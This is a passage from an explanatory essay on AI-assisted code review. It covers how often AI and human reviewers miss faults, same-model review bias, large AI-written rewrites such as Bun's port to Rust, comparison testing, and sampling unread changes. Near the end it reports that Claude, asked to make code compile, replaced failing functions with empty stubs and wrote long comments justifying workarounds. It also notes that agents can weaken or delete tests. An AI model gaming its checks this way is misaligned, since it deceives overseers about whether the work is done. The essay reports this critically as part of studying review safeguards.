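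The measure divides time by the size of the change, so it also improves if changes get bigger but take the same number of days. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which could account for some of the gain.

The study found no matching improvement in quality, but it measured quality by signs of a bad process, such as missing descriptions or very large changes, rather than by counting faults. Reviews that involved AI usually had more of these signs. Most of the increase came from one sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, so a bot that comments on everything triggers it automatically. The study gives no good reason to think AI made reviews better, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

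### Why two checks may not add up

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 50% of faults and a person catches 60%. If their errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the AI misses it, the AI misses half of the 40% that the person misses, so 20% escape both. If the AI finds only faults that the person would have found anyway, 40% still escape, the same as without the AI.

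Having an AI reviewer can also change how carefully the person reads. Suppose trust in it lowers the person's detection rate to 40%:

| Out of 100 faults | AI catches | Person catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 60 | 40 |
| Both, with independent errors | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Both, but the AI finds only what the person would | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Both, independent, and the person relaxes | 50 | 40 | 30 |
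| Both, but the relaxed person finds only what the AI found | 50 | 40 | 50 |

In the last row, adding the AI reviewer made the result worse than having the person work alone. If the errors were independent, the person's rate could fall much further, to 20%, before the team did worse than it would without AI.

Two of the benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the findings of AI and human reviewers overlap on real teams. The best systems in Pereira and colleagues' test found about a third of the faults that had got past a project's checks, and the models in Kumar's test found 15 to 31% of the issues people had flagged. The first figure would be close to zero if AI reviewers found only what people find, and the two figures would be about the same, as they nearly are, if AI and human reviewers missed problems independently. The tests used different models and different kinds of problem, so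 this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that AI and human reviewers find partly different problems.

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports a similar figure from Anthropic's retrospective analysis, in which the AI reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past outages of claude.ai. This is a second-hand account of a vendor's figure, so it deserves little weight by itself. If AI catches a third of the faults that a person misses, the combined miss rate in the example would be about 27%.

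AI filtering also makes faults rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare things. If the AI removes half of the faults before the reviewer looks, the reviewer could catch a smaller share of the rest, even if they don't trust the AI at all.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI reviewer leaves three comments on each of 800 changes a week. Checking those 2,400 comments at two minutes each takes 80 hours, half of the 160 review hours that the team in the earlier example had. If authors act on 16.6% of the comments, the team spends 12 minutes checking comments for each one they act on. If they act on 52.7%, it spends just under four.

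Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth posting:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking an AI reviewer's comment takes two minutes, a false alarm wastes another five, and a correct comment saves 30 minutes of later repair. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If the fault would take 50 hours to repair, even a 1% chance is enough. A comment about a typo that saves one minute isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes two minutes.

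A team should therefore not use a single confidence threshold for all comments. It should let the AI report severe problems even when uncertain, and suppress most remarks about style, even correct ones. Many teams seem to get the wrong mix. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said the AI missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said its comments were too wordy or complex at least that often.

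False alarms also make people pay less attention to later comments, so a fault can get through review even if the AI detects it. One interviewee said that early versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people were going to ignore it.

The timing of the AI's comments also matters because it affects who checks them. When the AI comments before anyone requests a review, the 80 hours of checking are done by the authors, who know the code and can dismiss a wrong comment quickly. When it comments during the review, the reviewers, who have the least time, often check the comments as well. This may be one reason why using AI for review was not linked to less difficulty in keeping up.

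### When one model writes and reviews

An AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may share its mistaken assumptions, just as the tests an agent writes for its own code can. In the vendor-sponsored survey reported by Kerner, 47% of respondents said their organisations use such reviewers. In the open-source conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents reviewed agent-written code only 928 times, but the same agent had written the code in 94% of those cases.

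Models may also favour their own work. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models grading open-ended answers were biased towards their own. Grading such answers differs from reviewing code, but an AI reviewer with this bias would be too lenient on code that the same model wrote.

OpenAI uses one underlying model to write and review code, and watches for this problem. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by its Codex agent, compared with 53% on human-written ones. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But these percentages don't account for faults that both the writer and the reviewer miss, because those faults produce no comments. In a separate OpenAI test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than of those in model-written code,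 and reducing its computing time hurt its performance more on the model-written code.

Asking the same model twice probably helps very little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, and the verdict was the same every time. Opus also seemed to have memorized the official fixes for many of the bugs, and it accepted wrong patches more often when it relied on that memory (71% against 46%). The wrong patches may have been harder to judge in those cases, but Opus could well have checked less when it had a memorized fix to rely on.

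A reviewer built on a different model should help more. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four commercial reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani concludes that a team should use reviewers that differ from each other.

This is less impressive than it looks, because nobody knows how many of the 617 flags were real faults. If all of them were, and the four tools were independent and equally good, so little overlap would mean each tool found only about 4% of the faults present. More likely, many flags were wrong or trivial, or the tools looked for different kinds of problem. A team can find out by checking how many of the serious faults a second reviewer finds were missed by the first.

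### Relying too much on the AI

OpenAI calls over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had reviewed too little after relying on AI. Respondents reported strategies that helped with the other main problems of AI review, but none for over-reliance.

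The million-pull-request study by Zhong and colleagues shows what over-reliance on AI reviewers might look like. When an agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. That person may have read the code carefully, but the comment would look the same if they had read only the summary. It would also count as a substantive review, so substantive review becomes a less reliable measure once AI writes the first assessment.

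None of these studies measured how many faults people catch with and without an AI reviewer, so the fall from 60% to 40% in the example is an assumption. Similar cases suggest it is reasonable, since the authors' notes at Cisco and the Consult tool's suggested themes may both have made people check less carefully.

Reviewers can read the change and write down their concerns before they see the AI's comments. This should keep the two checks more independent, but it loses most of the time an AI summary would save, so it makes most sense for risky changes. When the AI finds nothing, teams can also show which parts of the code it examined instead of a green tick.

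### The dispute over removing people

*The End of Code Review* makes the fullest case for ending routine human review. It argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including spreading knowledge, since they can explain any part of the code on request. It also argues that human reviewers can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines of AI-written code, so they approve whatever passes the tests, and the queue still grows. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, while a person sees a summary and steps in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high. People would still approve risky changes, new designs and code subject to regulation.

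Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote all the code, reviewed nearly all of it and often merged it themselves. Human review was optional. The team began with three engineers, and in five months it merged about 1,500 pull requests and built an internal product of about a million lines.

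Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, require human review of every pull request. The guidelines cite security and the need for a person to be responsible. A model can't easily take over that responsibility, because an organisation can't question or discipline it after an outage. Companies disagree about who is accountable when agents write and review the code and a machine merges it. In the survey reported by Kerner, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable and 14% the person who approved it.

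The argument for ending review is strongest as a criticism of current practice. Requiring human approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, as the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company show. If reviewers have four minutes to read 100 lines, the rule mostly identifies someone to blame when the code fails. Defenders of mandatory review need to explain how reviewers will find enough time, or accept that they will approve code they haven't properly read.

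The claim that agents already do the job better is much weaker. The essay relies partly on how many programming tasks agents can complete, but the patches that Shen and colleagues tested had passed the tests for such tasks, and the best AI reviewer still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. The essay also calls agent reviews instantaneous, whereas Anthropic says its own take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each, or roughly $16,000 a week for 800 changes. (The reviews by Opus in the Django test cost about nine cents at medium effort, so prices vary enormously with depth.)

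Its proposed safeguard is also incomplete, because a person who steps in only when the agents are unsure will never see the faults about which the agents are confidently wrong. That person is less likely to notice a subtle error when approving a summary than when approving the code.

OpenAI's experiment suggests that a team can work this way, but it is weaker evidence that most teams should. The product was an internal beta, so mistakes were easy to correct. The engineers had started with an empty repository, written strict rules for the code's structure and enforced them with software, and given the agents tools to run the application and read its logs. Even so, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they automated that work. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know whether the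 design will stay coherent over several years.

Osmani has AI sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes checking the ones it labels safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully, but makes every merge decision himself. He thinks a solo developer with no users can reasonably leave almost all review to AI, while a team with many users should have people review the parts of the code that could hurt someone. He also points out that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely identifies a requirement that nobody wrote down.

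The two sides disagree mainly about routine changes, since even *The End of Code Review* keeps human reviewers for high-risk ones. The case for dropping mandatory human review of routine changes is fairly good if a team can show that the changes really are routine and that its AI reviewer catches enough of their faults. Few teams can show that their AI reviewer catches enough, because only 22% of Kerner's respondents said their organisations track faults that reach users.

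### When each role is defensible

The more a team lets the AI decide, the more it needs to know about the faults the AI misses:

| Role | Defensible when |
|---|---|
| Explaining | The reviewer checks the explanation against the code, and reading the summary doesn't count as a review |
| Suggesting | A person checks each comment before posting it, and still looks for faults that the AI didn't mention |
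| Filtering | Authors deal with the comments before requesting review, and a clean result doesn't shorten the human review of risky code |
| Approving alone | Faults are cheap and easy to undo, the team has measured the AI's miss rate on its own code, a different model or a person wrote the change, a named person answers for it, and people still check a random sample |

Explaining and suggesting are reasonable uses of AI reviewers for almost any team today. Filtering is probably the best use for an overloaded team, because it moves work from reviewers to authors. Pereira and colleagues advise against using current AI reviewers to decide which changes merge. That seems right as a general rule, though it is too strict for the safest changes.

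A team can estimate when a change is worth human review after an AI has reviewed it. Suppose 1% of routine changes contain a fault, the AI catches half of those faults, and a person would catch 60% of the rest. Human review then prevents a fault in 0.3% of changes. If a review takes 28 minutes at $100 an hour, it costs about $47, so it pays for itself only when a fault would cost more than about $16,000. If the person would instead catch 60% of all faults, including every fault the AI catches, human review raises the share caught only from 50% to 60%, and the threshold rises to about $47,000.

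By this calculation, a fault in the wording of an internal page doesn't justify a human review, but a fault in the payment code that could cost $50,000 does, even in the less favourable case. The calculation leaves out what reviewers learn about the code and whether anyone wanted the change, so it understates the value of human review.

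## Accepting changes too large for anyone to read

At the reading pace of 300 lines an hour used in the earlier examples, one person would need about 1,783 hours, most of a working year, to read a change of 535,000 lines. The team of 20 reviewers, with 160 hours a week between them, would need 11 weeks and could review nothing else. They would still miss many faults, as reviewers do even in short changes.

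Changes of this size used to be rare, because rewriting a large program from scratch was expensive and had a terrible reputation. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics, and lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now rewriting large programs. Two other rewrites on its list, those of Bun and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent, show what teams rely on when they can't read all the new code.

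### Bun: a million lines in one pull request

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate all 1,448 Zig files into Rust in May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had a reason to make the project look good, but he is fairly open about what went wrong.

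Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read over both, then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust, and two others, working separately from the writer, looked for reasons the code would fail. A fourth applied the corrections. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, as many as 260 people could read in that time. Sumner read the agents' output for problems, compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching the differences. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

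Bun's existing tests largely replaced reading the code. They are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. Once all the tests passed on every platform, Sumner confirmed that they were actually running, tried some commands himself and merged the change, 11 days after starting.

By 8 July, Bun's team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a check that runs in every version of the program. Claude translated it as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of the version that users get, so the function call disappeared too. This broke live updating of web pages for some projects, although it still worked in the developers' own builds.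 Someone comparing the two lines would probably have missed the fault unless they knew that Rust leaves out `debug_assert!` checks.

In another case, Claude had used 64 as a temporary value for a block size. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on real projects that went over the limit. A comment next to the number called it a "stand-in", so a search for unfinished work might have found it. The tests missed both faults, and so did the AI reviewers, which used the same model that wrote the code.

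Later faults are hard to trace to the port. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August with many new features, as Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced in *Bun 1.4*. An October release fixed 166 more issues of all kinds, according to Sumner (2026) in *Bun v1.4.3*. One user's upgrade log, エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes four things that broke, but at least one, stricter reading of a settings file, looks deliberate.

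The stable release came 98 days after the merge, so the widely cited figure of 11 days leaves out much of the work. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) found that open pull requests from Bun's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Some of the delay and many of the pull requests were probably due more to new features than to the port. Even so, Bun's developers had far more changes waiting for review than they could read.

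### GitHub: one part at a time

GitHub rebuilt its Copilot runtime, the software that runs the agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models, in Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the new runtime has 800,000 lines of production code. Toub led the work, and coding agents wrote most of the code. His teammates reviewed it, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all of it.

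Unlike Bun, GitHub replaced its old program gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a rewrite spread over 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. An interface called N-API let the new Rust code work with the remaining old code.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
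| New code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time to port | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 128 |
| Hours to read it all at 300 lines an hour | 2,600 | About 2,670 |

At $100 an hour, reading either program once would cost more than $260,000, much more than the AI cost. If GitHub's 128 pull requests were equal in size, each had about 6,250 lines and would take 21 hours to read carefully. That is still far too long for an ordinary review, but a team can test a pull request of that size separately and undo it if it fails.

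Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and that code may never go away. Danjou, who objects to million-line merges in *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, ported a command-line tool one command at a time and kept the old and new versions side by side. Danjou's approach seems safer when nobody can read the whole change, because a new fault probably comes from the part just replaced. The case for it is also stronger now that AI can write the temporary code with little effort. But a gradual port is harder for a program like Bun, whose parts had circular dependencies.

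### Running the old and new programs side by side

Tests check only what someone thought to test. If a team has a working old version of a program, it can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, which is called comparison testing. People then read the differences in the results instead of the code. If 100,000 inputs produce 40 differences, someone has to explain those 40 cases.

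Agents translated about 25,000 lines of the code that reads and compiles JavaScript in Ladybird, a new web browser, from C++ to Rust, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). The developer required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output from the start and reported no regressions. This is close to an ideal case, because a compiler's output is easy to record and compare. Comparing programs that send emails or charge cards takes more care, because running both versions live would send each email or charge each card twice.

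Even a perfect result leaves some risk. If 100,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no differences, the true rate of differences is probably below 3 in 100,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5%. But a service with 10 million requests a day could still give almost 300 wrong answers daily. The inputs also have to resemble real use. For example, Bun's filename limit would have shown up only with a very large project.

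A looser standard makes the comparison less informative. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used AI to translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide improvements. Two agents can get the same benchmark score and still handle a user's files very differently.

The old program may also keep changing. In a post quoted by Willison, Daniel Stenberg describes agents that spent a little over three weeks converting curl's 185,000 lines of C into Rust. In that time curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and none of the Rust versions had those fixes.

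### Proving that code has a property

A formal proof can show that code has a certain property for every possible input. Someone states the property in precise logical terms, and software checks each step of the proof. Nobody has to read the proof, however long it is, but people do have to read the stated property, because it may allow something they didn't intend.

If the only property stated for a sorting function is that its output is in order, a function that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Writing statements like this for a whole program is hard, so proof is most practical for small parts where a fault would do serious harm, such as the code that decides who can open a file.

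Rust's compiler automatically provides a limited guarantee of this kind. Ordinary Rust code can't use memory after releasing it. The guarantee doesn't extend to blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers do some of the checking themselves. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in these blocks, mostly because Bun uses C and C++ libraries. The guarantee also covers only memory, so it didn't prevent the fault in live updating.

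### Releasing slowly and going back

Gradual release limits the harm from faults that get past every other check. Suppose a program has a million sessions a day and a fault affects one in 10,000. If everyone gets the new version at once, the fault affects about 100 sessions on the first day. If only 1% of users get the new version, the fault affects about one. The chance that it affects none is 37% on the first day and 5% over the first three days, so the team should wait at least three days before giving the new version to more people. The team also needs a way to notice a single failure, and some faults, such as slow damage to stored data, may not be visible for months.

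Bun had early users of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began using the Rust version on 17 June, two months before the stable release, and Willison found it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but a coding tool probably has little need for features such as live updating of web pages. GitHub was cautious in a different way. Its new Copilot runtime is fastest when it runs inside the same process as the program using it, but that mode was still optional in October.

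Going back to the old version gets harder with time. If the new version saves data in a format that the old one can't read, users who go back may lose their work. The old code also stops receiving fixes. Bun's users could reinstall the last Zig version, but its developers could not easily return to Zig, because they would have had to redo everything they had added in Rust since May. A team should therefore try going back before it needs to, and decide how long it will maintain the old version.

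### Why a rewrite is the favourable case

In a rewrite, a team can check the new program's output against the old program's for almost any input. This is useful even though the old program may have bugs of its own. For example, Claude copied an off-by-one error from Bun's Zig code, and the error began causing crashes once the lower filename limit made it reachable.

A new feature has no such reference. Suppose a shop starts refunding purchases to gift cards, and a customer's card has expired. The old program doesn't cover this case, so an agent will choose what happens, and if it also writes the tests, they will check for the behavior it chose. The million-line product that Lopopolo describes had no earlier human-written version for comparison. Willison had a similar problem on a smaller scale when he gave Claude a short prompt for a database extension and let it run for more than 12 hours.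 He found it "not remotely feasible" to review the code and wasn't sure what the result was worth.

One release can contain both kinds of change. Bun 1.4 added tools for handling images and controlling a browser, and the port's success is not evidence that these tools work.

### What people still have to judge

A person's time is best spent on whatever affects the most code. In Bun's case that was the translation guide, because a wrong rule there could spread through all 1,448 files. A rule about checks that are left out of the released version might have prevented the fault in live updating. For a new feature, people need to read the specification closely and settle cases like the expired gift card before an agent starts.

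People also need to judge the tests. Nobody is likely to read all 60,624 of Bun's Linux tests, but they existed before the port, and years of use had given people reasons to trust them. They also didn't need translating. If Claude had translated them, it could have changed what they checked.

Tests need protection because an agent can sometimes meet its goal by weakening the check on its work. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty versions. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until he told the AI reviewers to reject code that needed such comments. An agent told to make tests pass could delete a test, skip it or make it accept a wrong answer. Teams can keep the tests where agents can't edit them, require a person to approve any change to them, and compare the number of checks before and after the change.

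A team can also use mutation testing, which means breaking the program on purpose to measure how well its tests catch faults. Suppose a tool makes 200 small changes that should each cause a wrong result, such as replacing "less than" with "more than". If the tests still pass for 30 of these changes, they miss 15% of faults of this kind, and those 30 cases show where the team needs more tests.

Before accepting code that nobody has read, a team should be able to say that:

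- An old program or a specification that people have read defines what the code should do.
- The agents that wrote the code could not weaken the tests, and the tests catch most deliberate faults.
- If there is an old program, both versions have run on realistic inputs, and a person has explained every difference.
- People have read the parts that could do permanent damage, such as permission checks, payments and code that deletes data.
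- A small group of users will get the change first, someone will be watching for failures, and the team has tried going back.
- A named person will answer for the code and has time to fix it.

If a new feature can't meet these conditions, the team should ask for it in parts small enough to read.

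## Sampling what was not read and testing the reviewers

When people no longer read every change, a team usually learns about faults in the unread ones only when something breaks. Reading a random sample of the unread changes lets the team learn about such faults sooner. The sample reveals only the faults that reviewers notice, so the team also has to measure how many they notice.

### Three uses of a sample

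A team can sample changes to estimate how many faults escape, to stop bad batches, or to discourage careless submissions. An estimate can wait until after the changes merge, but it needs a large random sample. A batch check has to happen before the merge, but its sample can be smaller because it only has to distinguish a good batch from a bad one. Sampling discourages carelessness only if authors know that someone may read their change and tell them about any faults.

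Factories have long used sampling to check batches. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Inspectors couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but sending them out untested risked failures in battle. They therefore tested a random few and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the results. Harold Dodge, who helped to popularise the method, also wanted inspection to push producers to control quality themselves, so producers faced less inspection if their results were good and more if they were poor.

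The same idea could apply to pull requests. If a company reads a random 5% of its auto-approved changes and catches 60% of the faults in those it reads, it will catch 3% of the faulty changes. An author who submits 40 faulty changes a year then has a 70% chance of hearing about at least one. That might be enough to change the author's habits, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### How many changes to read

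Let p be the share of changes that are faulty, d the detection rate and n the number of changes in the sample. A randomly chosen change is faulty and the reader notices the fault with probability pd, so the reader finds nothing in it with probability 1 − pd. The chance of finding nothing in all n changes is (1 − pd)^n, which gives

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a 95% chance, a team has to read this many changes:

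| Share of changes that are faulty | With perfect reading | If readers catch 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

At the earlier figure of 28 minutes per change, reviewing 498 changes takes 232 hours, more than the example team of 20 reviewers has for review in a week.

If readers find no faults in a sample of n changes, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the fault rate p. If they catch every fault present, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to about 5% when pn = 3, so with 95% confidence p is below about 3 ÷ n. For 300 changes, the limit is about 1%. If readers catch only 60% of faults, the limit must be divided by 0.6, which raises it to about 1.7%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*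 that this correction is valid as long as readers catch at least the assumed share of faults.

Finding even one relevant sentence in a sample of discarded text considerably raises the upper limit on how many the software may have missed. In one example, software discards 70,000 sentences and people check 300 of them. If none of the 300 is relevant, they can be 97.5% confident that the software missed at most 853 relevant sentences. If one is relevant, the limit rises to 1,287, and if two are, it rises to 1,668.

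An estimate based on a few faults is also very rough. Suppose readers check 300 of 10,000 unread changes and find three faults. Dividing 1% by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 167 faulty changes in the 10,000, but the true number could plausibly be between about 35 and 480. That is precise enough to rule out thousands of escaped faults, but not to show whether this quarter was slightly better than the last.

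The sample has to come from the unread changes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking only the items people chose to read, however thoroughly, puts no useful limit on what is wrong with the rest. The changes people did read need a separate sample, because reviewers miss faults in those too.

### Stopping a bad batch

Suppose an AI agent opens 2,000 similar changes. Normally 1% are faulty, but a bad instruction can raise that to 10%. Someone reads 50 at random and catches 60% of the faults in them:

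| Rule | Chance of stopping a bad batch | Chance of stopping a normal batch |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the reader finds one fault | 95% | 26% |
| Stop if the reader finds two faults | 81% | 4% |

The stricter rule makes sense when a bad batch would do real damage. If delay is the main concern, the looser rule is probably better because it avoids holding up a quarter of the team's normal batches.

When a sample fails, the team should hold the batch, find what the faults have in common and read every change with the same feature. If the changes have already merged, the team may need to undo some of them and return that category of change to human review. After fixing the cause, the team needs a fresh sample to test whether the fix worked, because it used the old one to design the fix.

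Drawing another sample in the hope of a better result undermines the check. Under the looser rule, a bad batch passes 19% of the time. If the team draws two samples and accepts the batch when either passes, that rises to 34%.

### Reading more where a fault would cost more

Financial auditors often make an item's chance of selection proportional to its value, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. A software team can similarly group its unread changes by risk and read a larger share of the riskier groups.

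Suppose 500 of 10,000 unread changes touch payments or permissions. A random 300 would include only about 15 of them, so the team reads 150 from that group and 150 from the other 9,500. It finds three faults in the first group (2%) and one in the second (0.67%). Each rate has to count in proportion to the size of its group:

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.67% = 0.73%

Dividing by 0.6 gives about 1.2%, or 122 faulty changes. Treating the groups as one sample with four faults in 300 would nearly double the estimate.

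### One catastrophic change

Sampling measures common faults well but is very bad at finding a single rare one. If one of 10,000 unread changes would expose every customer's data, a random sample of 300 will include it 3% of the time, and reviewers who catch 60% of the faults in the changes they read will spot it less than 2% of the time.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for how much a team has to read, without finding anything, to be 95% sure that a pile of N changes contains fewer than m faulty ones. With perfect reading, it is N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)). For 10,000 changes:

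| To rule out | Changes to read |
|---|---|
| 100 or more faulty changes | 296 |
| 10 or more | 2,589 |
| Even one | 9,500 |

They also prove that no other way of choosing what to read can do much better if the guarantee must hold wherever the faults are. A good risk score improves the odds but provides no guarantee. Readers who catch 60% of faults would have a 40% chance of missing the dangerous change even if they read all 10,000 changes. Protection against it has to come mostly from required review of dangerous code and from gradual release.

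### How lawyers check what software discarded

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands, and software often selects the ones people read. Lawyers estimate what the software missed by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

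*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, an order from a 2023 patent case on FindLaw, describes one such test. Deal Genius had set aside 590,706 documents that did not match its keyword searches or that its reviewers had judged irrelevant. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The pile later grew to 662,502 documents, and the special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle disputes over the document search, estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

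O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search, which returned 28 documents. All 28 were relevant and none had been in the sample. The special master took this as a reason to doubt the test, but it is weak evidence because the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile. Even a perfectly run test would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. A random sample can estimate how many relevant documents are missing but is a poor way to find them, so the special master was right to order Deal Genius to review the results of another targeted search. A software team that finds a fault in its sample should likewise search the unread code for similar ones.

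The special master's other, stronger criticism was that the pile seemed to contain a huge number of emails outside the scope of the case, which lowered the elusion rate without making the search any better. A team could fool itself in the same way by adding thousands of trivial changes to its unread pile. As with reverts, it should report the estimated number of faults as well as the share.

A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software discards 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant, so it misses 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents and finds only 55%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that people reviewed as well as the discarded ones,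 because an elusion test alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found.

Lawyers have sometimes treated 2,399 documents as a standard sample size, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls "an odd fixation on the number 2399". A sample of that size gives a margin of error of two percentage points, which is too wide to be much use for estimating a rate of 0.08%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure the share of relevant documents found. Ahmadia and colleagues say that measuring that share to within five points takes a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. For code, the sample would need about 385 faulty changes, and if 1% of changes are faulty, someone would have to read about 38,500 changes to find that many.

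Courts don't always require these tests. In a 2026 antitrust case against LinkedIn, generative AI identified the relevant documents, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that people checked samples from each category it assigned. The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, but the judge refused to order them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026).

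### False threats at airports

All these calculations need a value for d. Airports measure something close to it by inserting pre-recorded images of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording how many of the inserted images each screener catches. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their scores are too low.

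*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats, in line with the roughly 80 to 90% reported in earlier studies. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave one. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The detection rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more false threats also do better in certification tests.

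In the best available code review trial, by Fregnan and colleagues, about half of the participants found each of the two planted faults, which is much worse than airport screeners do. A wrong discount rule is harder to recognise than a gun, and screeners get constant practice and feedback. People tend to miss rare things, and false threats should counteract this by making targets less rare. Planting faults in code might therefore improve review as well as measure it, but the measured detection rate would then apply only while the planting continues.

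### Planting faults in code

The most realistic faults for testing reviewers are ones the team has already fixed. Someone can put one back into a new change of the same kind and see whether the reviewer notices.

If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted faults, the best estimate of d is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%. Using 43% to be cautious raises the upper limit after 300 clean changes from 1.7% to 2.3%. Reviewing 40 planted changes at 28 minutes each takes about 19 hours.

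Results for individual reviewers are far less reliable. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults has about a 9% chance of finding at most one of five planted faults. In a team of 20 such reviewers, one or two would look incompetent by chance. The team should pool the results, and managers should not use them in anyone's performance review.

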